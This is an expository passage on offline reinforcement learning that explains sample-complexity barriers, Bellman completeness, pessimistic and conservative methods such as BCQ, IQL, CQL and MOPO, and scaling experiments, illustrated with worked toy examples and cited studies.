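In the lock, the log lacks examples of the decisive action. A log that covers every policy would include them, but another difficulty arises when there are many states. A learner with a neural network chooses from a function class, the set of functions that the network can compute. Realizability is the condition that this class contains the correct action values.

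In supervised learning, the corresponding condition is enough. A learner can discard the functions that fit the labels badly, and the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the class, not on the number of possible inputs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that this reasoning fails in offline RL. Its example has two actions, a class of only two functions, and a log whose coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, yet the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

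In the undiscounted version of the example, a learner chooses between a sure reward of 3/8 and a lottery. The lottery leads to one of many rooms, and each room leads either to a prize of 1 or to nothing. The log also contains decoy rooms, which no policy can reach from the start. A decoy leads either to nothing or to a separate place, Z, whose reward is not in the log. The decoys are unmarked, and the learner does not know which of two worlds it is in.

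| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are real | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize from a real room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of reaching Z from a decoy | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Expected prizes in 800 logged room visits | 100 | 100 |
| Expected arrivals at Z | 300 | 300 |
| Expected visits that lead to nothing | 400 | 400 |
| Value of the lottery | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The sure reward is better in World 1 and the lottery is better in World 2, but the totals in the log are the same for both. To tell the worlds apart, a learner has to link several entries that involve the same room. For example, one entry might show that the lottery led to a room, and another might show what happened next in that room. When there are far more rooms than log entries, such matches hardly ever occur.

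A black-and-white image of only 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. The proof shows that in a problem of this kind with that many states, even 500 million examples would be too few to choose reliably.

Knowing the possible values doesn't help identify the decoys. The reward at Z is 1/3 in World 1 and 1 in World 2, so all rooms in the same world, real or decoy, have the same value. The class therefore needs only two functions, one for each world.

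### How extra data can do harm

Without the decoys in the log, the problem would be easy. Of 800 visits to real rooms, about 200 would lead to the prize in World 1 and 400 in World 2. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the problem that decoys create over-coverage, meaning that the log includes irrelevant states that hide the information in the relevant ones. An online learner would never enter a decoy, so it could play the lottery a few dozen times and count the prizes.

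Extra inputs do not cause this trouble in supervised learning if their labels are correct and the class contains the right function. A label giving a room's value would help to separate the two functions, even if the room was a decoy, but the log in the example records only where each room led.

A log normally comes from somebody acting in the same world, so states that no policy can reach may seem artificial. The researchers therefore built a second example in which a mixture of policies produces the log. It stacks many layers of rooms, so Z is reachable but extremely rare. The number of examples needed still grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon.

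This second example uses separate four-tuples taken from particular steps. Jia and colleagues proved that using complete episodes from a single logging policy would not solve the problem when the goal is to estimate the value of a given policy. The number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the horizon H, even when the coverage coefficient grows only as H³ and the function class contains the correct values for that policy.

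Complete episodes do help under a stronger assumption. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume that the log covers all policies and that every policy's action values are a weighted sum of d known features. The number of complete episodes a learner needs then grows only polynomially with d, the horizon and the coverage coefficient, and does not depend on the number of states. The result relies on skipping over certain states, which is easy when the log shows what happened several steps later.

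### Closure under backups

The classic guarantees for fitted Q iteration rely on a stronger condition, called Bellman completeness, which requires that applying a backup to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Otherwise, a round may have targets that no function in the class matches. This causes an error that carries into later rounds and that more data cannot remove.

The lottery example does not satisfy this condition. Suppose the learner starts with the value function for World 1 and applies a backup in World 2. A real room gets a value of 1/2, because it leads to the prize of 1 half the time. A decoy gets 1/6, because half the time it leads to Z, which has a value of 1/3 under the World 1 function. The class would need a separate function for each arrangement of real rooms and decoys. With 100 rooms, 25 of them real, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ arrangements.

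A larger network does not necessarily solve this problem. In supervised learning, adding functions to a class can only make it more likely to contain the right one, although choosing among them may then take more data. Closure under backups, however, requires the class to contain the backup of each added function, so a richer class can violate the condition more severely, as Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*.

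Fitted Q iteration needs only a manageable amount of data when the log covers every policy and Bellman completeness holds. But logs of mediocre behaviour rarely cover every policy, so it is more useful to ask whether Bellman completeness is enough when the log covers only one good policy.

### Knowing the values without knowing what to do

In an example from Zhan and colleagues, a learner can go left for a guaranteed reward of 1, or right to a state where one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The log contains no actions taken in that state. The best policy earns 1 by either route, so the correct values of left and right are equal. A learner that looks only at these values may go right and then have to guess which action to take, even with unlimited data.

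Here the learner can avoid the mistake by preferring the route that the log covers. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives a harder version in which the learner cannot easily tell which route the log covers. The function class in this version has four members, contains the correct values and is closed under backups. The log covers the best policy with a coefficient of at most 2.

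The learner first chooses between two actions, u and v. One has an average reward of 0.5 and the other 0.5 + Δ. The action with the higher average reward leads through one of many intermediate states to a safe junction, where the only logged action has a reward of 1. The other leads through a different set of intermediate states to a trap, where the same logged action has a reward of 0. The trap also has two unlogged actions, with rewards of 1 and −2, and nothing in the log shows which is which.

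A learner with full knowledge could earn 1 at either junction, so the correct values of u and v differ only by Δ. If Δ is 0.01, a learner that wrongly chooses the action leading to the trap and then takes the logged action earns 1.01 less than the best policy. Guessing between the unlogged actions is worse, because their average reward is −0.5. In simpler problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by 0.01 reduces the reward by only 0.01.

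The learner has two ways to find the safe route. It can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ², or 10,000, examples. Alternatively, it can look for an intermediate state that appears both in an entry showing which first action led there and in an entry showing where it led next. With a million states, this takes on the order of √S, or 1,000, examples. For a general target ε, the number of examples needed is at least on the order of

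(1/ε) × min(√S, 1/Δ²)

It can therefore be arbitrarily large if there are enough states and Δ is small enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei extend the proof to complete episodes with a more elaborate construction, so having complete episodes does not remove the difficulty in general.

Small errors can also matter more here than in supervised learning. A regression model that predicts every value to within 0.01 is a good one, but a policy based on equally accurate values can lose a hundred times that amount, because those values assume perfect choices later on, and the learner may not know how to make them.

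### Estimation error and decision difficulty

Liu, Snyder and Wei use this observation to divide the problem into two parts. The learner first keeps every value function that fits the log well enough, then chooses a policy that does as well as possible across the worlds in which those functions could be correct. Its average shortfall satisfies

shortfall ≤ decision difficulty + λ × estimation error

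The estimation error measures how badly the remaining value functions can violate the backup equation, averaged over the states and actions that the best policy visits. Better coverage and more data reduce it. The decision difficulty is the loss in the worst plausible world when the learner chooses as cautiously as possible. The weight λ sets how strongly the calculation discounts worlds that fit the remaining value functions poorly.

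One of their examples shows why the two parts differ. Suppose the log leaves two possibilities for a single decision. In one, action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0, and in the other these values are reversed. The best the learner can do is toss a coin, which loses 0.5 on average in either case. Now add an action z that is worth 0.99 in both. The learner is just as uncertain about x and y, but it can take z and lose only 0.01.

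Three conditions can limit the decision difficulty. The best action may be clearly better than the next best in every state, so that small errors in estimated value do not change the choice. With continuous actions, the loss may grow steadily as the learner moves away from the best action. Or the objective may penalize departures from a reference policy. This changes which policy is best and prevents abrupt switches between actions of nearly equal value.

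Liu, Snyder and Wei also identify three ways to control the estimation error, including Bellman completeness, and show that each works with any of the three conditions on the decision. So when the log covers only one good policy, Bellman completeness helps only with estimation.

### When the log is enough

The worst cases above depend on long sequences of decisions and many states, and real problems may have neither. With three decisions and two actions, random behaviour opens a lock once in eight attempts on average. A lock also needs a separate state for each step, so with five states it can have at most four steps, and random behaviour opens it once in 16 attempts on average, however long the episodes are. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the problem is tractable if either the horizon or the number of states is fixed.

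The hospital study of diuretics had 60 states, two actions and roughly eight decisions per stay. If doctors had chosen each treatment by coin toss, any given sequence of eight choices would have appeared about once in 2⁸ = 256 stays. If they had instead chosen the less common option for one patient in five in every state, a sequence of eight less common choices would have appeared about once in 5⁸ = 390,625 stays, and the study had only 36,570. This is a worst case, since good treatment is unlikely to require the less common choice every time. But it shows that even when the horizon is short, a log may not cover a policy that differs greatly from normal practice.

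When there are very many states, a learner needs other kinds of structure. Each row of the table lists a combination of conditions under which the amount of data needed does not depend directly on the number of states.

| What the log covers | What else has to hold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All policies | The function class is closed under backups | Zhan and colleagues |
| All policies | Every action has a predictable result, and the class contains the correct values | Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
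| Every state that any action could lead to, even from unreachable states | The class contains the correct values | Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
| All policies, in complete episodes | Every policy's values are a weighted sum of known features | Tkachuk and Weisz |
| One good policy | The learner pays a penalty for departing from the log, and has classes containing the resulting best values and the ratios of that policy's visits to the log's | Zhan and colleagues |
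| One good policy | The class contains the correct values and is closed under backups, and the best action is clearly better than the rest | Liu, Snyder and Wei |

The second and third rows show why the lottery is hard. If each room always led to the same place, chance could not hide the difference between the two worlds. If the log had to cover every place the rooms could lead to, it would include the reward at Z, which differs between the worlds.

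The last two rows are the most relevant to logs of mediocre behaviour, because they require coverage of only one good policy. Their other conditions are hard to verify, so a developer may not know whether the guarantees apply to a particular log. The ratios in the fifth row depend on a policy that the learner has not found, and Steier notes that practitioners can rarely check Bellman completeness.

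## How should a learner treat actions the log does not show?

Developers can rarely check these conditions, but every learner must somehow handle actions missing from the log. At M, the network in the running example assigns "untried" a value of 14, while its true reward may be 20 or −20. Most methods keep the learner away from such actions. They restrict its choices to logged ones, train it without using the estimate of 14, or deliberately lower that estimate. A newer approach trains the policy on many worlds that fit the log so that, once deployed, it can identify which of them it is in.

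### Staying near the logged actions

Fujimoto and colleagues, who named extrapolation error, also proposed a remedy called batch-constrained Q-learning. The simplest version uses a table and changes only the set of actions that the maximum covers:

Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over the actions a′ that the log contains in s′

This restriction led the learner to the route worth 10. If every action has a predictable result, and the log shows at least one action in every state it reaches except where an episode ends, a learner under this restriction finds the best policy that uses only logged actions. From any logged state, that policy is at least as good as the logging policy. This guarantee fails when results are random, because the learner would accept an action that succeeded once by luck.

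A table does not work for continuous actions such as a steering angle, because almost no angle appears twice. The neural version therefore trains a network to generate actions like those logged in a given state. It draws n candidates, lets another network adjust each by at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n at 1 and Φ at 0, the learner only imitates the logged behaviour. As n grows and Φ covers the whole range of actions, the method approaches ordinary Q-learning. Two networks estimate each value, and the target gives more weight to the lower estimate. For example, if the estimates are 14 and 2 and the lower one has a weight of 0.75, the combined estimate is 5. Fujimoto and colleagues tested the method on a log from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions, and the learner did much better than the noisy expert.

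Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a much simpler restraint can work about as well. They took an existing online method, TD3, and added a cloning term. The policy π then maximises the following, averaged over the log:

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first part favours actions with high estimated values, the second penalises distance from the logged action a, and λ sets the balance between them. This change takes one line of code, and the only other change was rescaling the inputs. On simulated robot tasks, the method matched more complicated ones in less than half the running time.

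Fujimoto and Gu also found that policies trained with every offline method they tested, including their own, had scores that varied greatly from one episode to the next and depended on exactly when training stopped. TD3 trained online had neither problem. They suspect that the offline policies reach states missing from the log, where restricting their actions gives little protection.

### A ceiling on mediocre data

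A cloning term also limits how far a policy can improve. Suppose an action is a number, its value is −a², and the logged actions are centred on 2. The best action is 0, but a policy that maximises −λa² − (a − 2)² will choose

a = 2/(1 + λ)

With λ at 1 the learner chooses 1, and with λ at 3 it chooses 0.5. It does not reach 0 for any finite λ, even though the value function is exactly right, and more data of the same kind would not help. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general result and confirms it in a two-dimensional version of this problem, where policies trained with three kinds of cloning term stopped short of the best action.

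The paper's remedy has the policy imitate the action of a slowly updated copy of itself, instead of the logged action, when the copy's action lies closer to the direction in which estimated value rises. The replacement gets less weight if its value is unusually far from the average for that state. On a log of mixed mediocre and expert behaviour from the hopping robot, this raised the score of Fujimoto and Gu's method from 98.0 to 111.6, where an expert scores 100. Scores rose in most of the other comparisons but fell in a few. The remedy relies more on estimated values, so it should help most where the log is good enough to make them accurate.

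Some methods penalise departures from the logged proportions instead of distance from the logged action. They maximise the expected value minus η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The resulting policy takes each action with probability proportional to μ(a)exp(Q(a)/η), where μ(a) is the action's logged share. Since "untried" has a share of zero, the policy never takes it. But with η at 10, the policy goes fast in only 33% of visits to M, because only ten of the sixty logged travellers did. Batch-constrained Q-learning would go fast every time. When the log is mediocre, restricting a policy to the logged actions loses much less value than keeping it close to the logged proportions.

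### Learning without the missing values

The estimate of 14 does harm only if the learner uses it. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to carry out repeated backups without ever computing the value of an action missing from the log. Their method, implicit Q-learning, learns a separate value V(s) for each state by minimising an expectile loss over the logged actions:

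|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise, so actions valued above V(s) get weight τ and those valued below it get weight 1 − τ. When τ is 0.5, the weights are equal and V is the average value of the logged actions. A higher τ moves V towards the value of the best logged action.

At M, the log has fifty actions worth 1 and ten worth 10. V settles where the two groups balance:

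τ × 10 × (10 − V) = (1 − τ) × 50 × (V − 1)

| τ | V at M | Higher-valued action at A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | quit |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | enter |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | enter |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | enter |

The value of "enter" is V at M, and "quit" is worth 3, so the learner prefers entering once τ passes about 0.59. At τ = 0.5, the method reduces to the single improvement step described earlier. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that V approaches the value of the best logged action as τ approaches 1, and their method did much better than single-step methods on mazes that require stitching.

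Q is fitted to the target r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error, so it averages an action's good and bad outcomes before the expectile loss compares that action with others. If the expectile loss were applied to the targets directly, an action that succeeded one time in ten could look good because of those successes.

Finally, the method clones the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)). With τ at 0.7 and β at 1, the policy almost always goes fast at M, enters at A in 75% of trips and earns a return of about 8.2 from A. A larger β brings that return close to 10.

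*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds on this method, gives 0.7 as the typical τ. With that setting, the learner can miss rare good actions. If only one in a thousand travellers had gone fast, V at M would be 1.02, and the learner would quit at A. Raising τ would help, but then V would depend on very few examples.

### Lowering values where evidence is thin

Pessimistic methods assign deliberately low values to untried actions. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the principle as choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world. When values are stored in a table, a learner can apply this principle by subtracting c/√n, for some constant c, from the value of an action with n examples, since the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

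When c is 10, "fast" has a penalised value of 10 − 10/√10 ≈ 6.8 and "slow" has 1 − 10/√50 ≈ −0.4. The log has no examples of "untried", so its penalty is unlimited and the learner does not choose it. At A, "quit" has a value of 3 − 10/√40 ≈ 1.4 and "enter" has 6.8 − 10/√50 ≈ 5.4, so the learner chooses "enter" and then "fast", which is the best route in the log.

A stronger penalty would lead the learner to choose the worse option. The route through M requires two uncertain estimates and quitting requires one, so the learner quits once c exceeds about 23. It then gets a return of 3 instead of 10, although the log shows every step of the better route.

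Neural networks need another method, because almost every state is new and n is rarely more than 1. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. For each logged state s and action a, the loss is

α[log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)] + ½(Q(s,a) − target)²

The sum covers all possible actions a′, and its logarithm is close to the highest estimate. With estimates of 1, 10 and 14 at M, the logarithm is 14.02. Training therefore mainly lowers the 14, which is the estimate for "untried", and no logged reward for that action raises it again. The term −Q(s,a) raises the estimates for logged actions, which partly offsets the downward pressure on them.

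In a table with α at 1, the estimates at M settle at about 5.2 for "fast" and 2.0 for "slow", while "untried" keeps falling. The estimate for "slow" is now too high, since it earns 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is below its true value, but they do not claim that every estimate will be too low. Here the policy mostly chooses "fast", which has an estimate of 5.2 and a true reward of 10.

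The estimate for "fast" falls so far because only one logged visit in six was fast. A million more trips in the same proportions would almost eliminate a penalty of 10/√n, but would leave the 5.2 unchanged unless the developer reduced α. The theory allows a smaller α as data accumulate, but the developer has to choose it. Levine and colleagues note that the method tends to underestimate too much. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method's scores fell as the share of random behaviour in mixed logs rose.

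### Penalties on a learned model

A learner with a model of the world can penalise the model's uncertainty instead. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train several networks to predict the next state and reward, then train a policy on imagined episodes. In these episodes the reward is

r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

where u estimates the model's error. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. Unlike a cloning term, this penalty lets the policy take unlogged actions where the model seems reliable. Yu and colleagues contrast it with a similar method, MOReL, which ends the imagined episode once uncertainty passes a threshold. A gradual penalty allows a few risky steps on the way back to familiar ground.

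The learner's choice depends on u, the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. Suppose the networks predict 14 on average for "untried", with a standard deviation of 8. With λ at 1, the penalised reward is 6, and the learner goes fast. If the networks have all learned the same misleading pattern, the standard deviation might be only 1. The penalised reward is then 13, and the learner takes "untried". Networks that extrapolate in the same way will agree even when they are wrong.

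The λ that theory requires is also very large. When rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the general version of the proof uses a λ of 99. If the predicted probabilities may be wrong by 2 percentage points, the penalty is 1.98, about twice the highest reward. Developers therefore estimate u by rules of thumb and tune λ, which weakens the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the log contains it. But the approach is still used, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies it to real robots.

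### Averaging over possible worlds

A pessimistic learner plans for the world where "untried" returns −20. A Bayesian learner gives each possible world a probability and maximises the average return across them. If it makes a single trip and considers both worlds equally likely, "untried" returns 0 on average, so the learner still goes fast. The two approaches differ when the policy can respond to the results of its own actions.

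*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays 1 half the time and is the only one in the log. The policy will make 100 pulls. Networks trained on the log make similar predictions for the familiar arm but different ones for the other, where their estimated uncertainty is about ten times larger. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the learner always pulls the familiar arm and earns 50 on average. The Bayesian policy uses its past results, so it can try the other arm a few times and keep the better one. If the new arm pays 90% of the time, pulling it every time would earn 90 on average. If it pays 10% of the time, trying it five times reduces average earnings by 2.

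The policy's parameters stay fixed after training. It still adapts within an episode because its input includes the episode's history so far and it was trained on many hypothetical worlds, some with a good second arm and some with a bad one.

To apply this to robots, Ni and colleagues trained 100 models and used only one of them in each imagined episode. They needed long episodes to control overestimation without a penalty. After H imagined steps, the target is the sum of the predicted rewards plus γ^H times an estimated value. With γ at 0.99, an estimate that is 10 too high adds 9.5 to the target after 5 steps, 5.3 after 64 and 0.06 after 512.

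Long predictions accumulate errors. Ni and colleagues normalised the signals inside the models and ended an episode only when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the log. Episodes routinely ran for 64 to 512 steps. When they stopped episodes earlier, at a level of disagreement that 10% of the log exceeded, the average score on 12 walking and hopping datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the learner severely overestimated its values.

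Across 33 datasets, the method achieved the best mean result so far on 7, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Its averages were lower than those of the best pessimistic methods in all four groups of tasks. The gap was small for the 12 walking and hopping datasets (80.1 against 83.6) but large in the mazes (28.8 against 64.9). Results depended on the log:

| Type of log | Datasets | Among the best methods |
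|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

When Ni and colleagues added a strong penalty to their own method, it did worse on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. But on one narrow log from the hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. These results are good evidence that pessimism is not always best, but not that it is usually worse. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by running the policies in the real task, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible with only a log.

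### What pessimism can guarantee

The main argument for pessimism takes a few lines. Suppose the true value of every action lies within b of its estimate, where b is larger for actions with less data. A pessimistic learner picks the action with the highest value of estimate minus b. Its true value is at least that high, and therefore at least as high as the best action's estimate minus the best action's b. The best action's estimate can itself be too low by b, so

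shortfall ≤ 2 × b for the best action

The same holds in comparison with any other action. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as any good action the log covers well, even if it knows little about the rest. With the penalties used at M, the shortfall relative to "fast" is at most 2 × 3.16 = 6.3, and the actual shortfall is zero. Buckman and colleagues point out that a learner that trusts its estimates may instead need informative data on every policy to be sure of a good result.

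Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, nevertheless found that pessimism has no large advantage in the worst case. They studied single decisions and compared rules that choose the highest

average reward + α/√n

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral and a positive α makes it optimistic. For a wide range of α, the worst-case shortfall is the same up to a logarithmic factor, and depends on the action with the fewest examples. No rule can do much better in the worst case, because that action may be the best one. There is also a proof that no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every problem. For any rule that does well on one problem, there is another problem where it does far worse than a rule suited to that problem.

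The choice between pessimism and optimism depends on what the log is likely to contain. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has plenty of data. Optimism needs plenty of data on all the bad actions, so that none of them looks good by chance. Suppose there are ten actions, and a random five have unlimited data while the others have one example each. Pessimism then has the better guarantee for at least 251 of the 252 ways to choose the five. With two actions, each rule has the better guarantee half the time.

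For sequences of decisions, Xiao and colleagues proved similar upper limits on the data needed by a pessimistic learner and by one that trusts the averages in the log. They do not expect pessimism to have a major worst-case advantage in this setting either. They add that the usual benchmarks steer research towards pessimistic methods, because the logs in those benchmarks tend to cover a good course of action.

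These results are compatible because the worst case includes logs where nobody tried the best action, and no rule can handle those reliably. The guarantee for pessimism compares the learner only with what the log covers. It is therefore a strong reason to be pessimistic when the log covers a decent alternative well, but a weak one when all the actions it covers are poor.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

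Benchmark scores can also make a pessimistic learner seem to use rewards better than it does. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard logs with zeros or random numbers, or reversed their signs. On several logs from the hopping robot, the learned policies still did better than the logging policy and the clone, and some did better than policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged this.

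Li and colleagues attribute the result to the learner's pessimism combined with a pattern in the data. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to courses of action that lead out of the log, so it tends to choose those it can continue for a long time within the log. The researchers call this tendency a survival instinct. In these logs, an episode stopped when the robot fell, so the longest recorded courses were also the best, a pattern they call a positive bias. A clone does not look ahead, so it can take logged actions that lead to a state where the records stop.

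Whether this helps depends on the log. On logs from a running robot whose episodes all lasted 1,000 steps, policies trained on false rewards were in most cases at best about as good as the clone. Logs with more varied behaviour also required better rewards, because they contained many ways to continue, some of them poor. The effect was strongest with two provably pessimistic methods, while conservative Q-learning with false rewards failed almost completely on logs from a two-legged walker.

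The log of 100 trips has little helpful bias of this kind. With every reward set to zero and a penalty of 10/√n, "quit" is worth −1.6 and "enter" is worth −2.8, so the learner quits at A. Travellers from B go slow at M, because more logged travellers did. The policy earns 2.8 on average over the 100 starts, close to the log's 2.7. Given the true rewards, the learner would earn 10.

The same tendency to stay close to the logged behaviour can keep a policy safe. Li and colleagues proved that if the log contains only safe states, and some policy can remain within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will rarely leave them. In tests on a safety benchmark, they deleted every step with a recorded safety cost and trained ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest, which performed comparably to the best specialised methods except in one group of tasks. But if the logged behaviour is consistently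 harmful, staying close to it preserves the harm, and correct rewards may not be enough to prevent this.

Li and colleagues suggest training on false rewards as a routine check. If the score hardly changes, the benchmark shows more about how people collected the data than about the learner's use of rewards.

### The price of one trial

If someone uses the policy for 100 more trips, the possible totals are as follows.

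| Learner | "Untried" pays −20 | "Untried" pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimate of 14 and never changes | −2,000 | 2,000 |
| Keeps to logged actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tries "untried" once, then keeps the better action | 970 | 2,000 |

A learner that takes only the actions shown in the log avoids disaster in the bad world but gives up half the possible return in the good one. Optimistically committing to an unlogged action, with no ability to change course, is much riskier than trying it once. Each trip in this network visits M only once, so to change course the policy would also have to remember results from one trip to the next.

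Let p be the probability that "untried" pays 20, and N the number of trips left, including the trial. In the good world, the learner gains 10 on each of the N trips. In the bad one, it loses 30 once, because it gets −20 instead of 10. The trial pays on average when 10pN exceeds 30(1 − p), or

N > 3(1 − p)/p

At p = 1/2, the trial breaks even over 3 trips and is worthwhile over more. The break-even point is 27 trips at p = 0.1 and 297 at p = 0.01. Since p can't be estimated from the log, someone has to estimate it from similar networks or expert knowledge, or accept the value implied by how a set of neural networks happens to extrapolate. If the reward were noisy, settling the question would take more than one trial, and the loss from testing would rise.

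The calculation adds up gains and losses that may fall on different people. At p = 1/2, the traveller who makes the trial loses 10 on average, while each later traveller gains 5. The first traveller gains on average only if p is above 3/4. If one person makes all the trips, that person bears the losses and collects the gains. In a hospital, the patient who receives the untried treatment bears the risk, and most of the benefit goes to later patients. If the treatment works but is never tried, every later patient goes without it, and no record will show what they lost.

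Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical. The trial looks worse as the possible harm grows. If the loss from the bad outcome were 30,000 instead of 30, the break-even point at p = 1/2 would be 3,000 trips. If the harm is a death, a favourable average does not settle whether anyone may impose that risk on the first patient.

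## Does more data remove the difficulty?

Whether a bigger log can make a trial unnecessary depends on what the extra data contain. More trips by travellers who behave the same way would add no information about "untried" at M. Even if the logging policy took "untried" once in every 100,000 visits to M, a log of a million trips, with 600,000 visits to M, would include only about six examples.

Widening the data's coverage is different from adding more of the same data. Six travellers who deliberately took "untried" would provide as much evidence about it as that log of a million trips.

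Even complete coverage may not be enough for a learner to handle longer tasks, which developers also hope to achieve with more data. The learner has to carry information back through hundreds or thousands of decisions, and its estimates can go wrong along the way.

### Data for the values and data for the policy

A learner that has estimated action values must still turn them into a policy, and too little data can limit either step. In 2024 the usual explanation for disappointing results was inaccurate value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this explanation in eight simulated environments. They trained the values first, held them fixed, then used them to train a policy. Over 15,488 training runs, they varied the amount of data for each step separately. If extra data for the values raises the score and extra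 data for the policy does not, the values are the bottleneck.

In most environments, how the researchers derived a policy from the values mattered more than how they learned the values. They compared weighted cloning, the last step of implicit Q-learning, with Fujimoto and Gu's approach, which follows the slope of the estimated value (a policy gradient) and adds a cloning term. The gradient method at least roughly matched weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. On a varied log of a walking robot's behaviour, the gradient method scored 191 and weighted cloning scored 99 using the same values.

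Weighted cloning makes poor use of a log because a few examples can dominate training. An action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². The policy also cannot go beyond mixtures of the logged actions. Park and colleagues found that weighted cloning's scores always depended on how much data the policy was trained on, so a developer who collected more data only to improve the value estimates would waste much of it.

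The main exception was a large maze with long episodes and a reward only at the goal, where the method of learning the values mattered more.

### Unfamiliar states

The same study measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's, both in held-out states from the log and in the states the policy reached when it ran. The researchers then continued training the policies with new interaction. In many of the six tasks, the error in the log's states hardly changed, while the error in the states the policies visited fell. Apparently the policies were about as good as they would get in states like those in the log, and lost most of their reward elsewhere. Fujimoto and Gu had suspected something similar when they saw how erratic offline policies were.

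Park and colleagues compared logs from experts with different amounts of random noise in their actions. More noise made the logged actions worse but took the expert into more states, and the learned policies generally improved. The researchers advise developers who can influence the log to prioritise coverage of states over near-perfect behaviour, particularly around the states that a good policy would visit.

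A developer who cannot change the log can still correct the policy while it runs. At each step, the program nudges the chosen action a in the direction that raises its estimated value:

a ← a + β × (slope of Q at a)

This takes one extra line of code and improved the scores on many tasks. It also relies on value estimates in states the log may not cover, so it is safer where those estimates generalise well.

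### A billion transitions

Several of the same researchers then asked whether existing methods could solve hard problems if the log were large enough. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), they generated logs of up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks. Offline RL research had typically used about a million.

In one task, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze, which can take thousands of steps. In two others, a robot arm has to solve 20-button and 24-button versions of the puzzle "Lights Out", where pressing a button switches it and its neighbours. In the last, the arm has to move eight cubes into given positions. The learner must reach whatever goal it is given, and is rewarded only for getting there.

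The researchers designed the logs so that exploration would not be the obstacle. Scripts walked to random places, pressed buttons in arbitrary order, or moved random cubes to random positions, without information about the test goals. The learners received exact positions instead of camera images, and the researchers removed some goals that might have required behaviour beyond the log. As a check, they trained the same methods on logs from the same scripts for shorter tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, and the methods generally improved as those logs grew.

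On the four long tasks, the four standard methods levelled off far below full success. Implicit Q-learning succeeded about 20% of the time on the 20-button puzzle, whether the log held 10 million, 100 million or a billion transitions, because the policy reached one of the five goals almost every time and never reached the others. On the task with eight cubes, all four methods, including a modern form of cloning, scored zero at every log size.

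Bigger networks did not solve the problem either. Park and colleagues trained networks with up to 591 million parameters, about 35 times the size of their smaller ones. Each run at the largest size took eight days. Success rose somewhat on some tasks, but sometimes it stalled or fell. The researchers also tried transformers, more flexible policies, larger sets of value networks, different learning rates and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped in the maze, but none worked across all four tasks.

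### Errors that grow with distance

Park and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up as backups carry values from the goal towards the start. To test this explanation without the complications of robots, they used a combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states. One of two actions moves the learner to the next state, and the other sends it back to the beginning. The learner receives a reward of −1 for each step until the lock opens.

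The earlier lock was hard because random behaviour almost never reached the end. Here the log covers every action in every state equally, so nothing is left unexplored. A learner that stored its values in a table could compute them exactly by repeated backups, but the researchers used a neural network, whose estimates are never quite exact.

They compared ordinary backups with 64-step ones. An n-step backup adds up the next n logged rewards before it uses an estimate:

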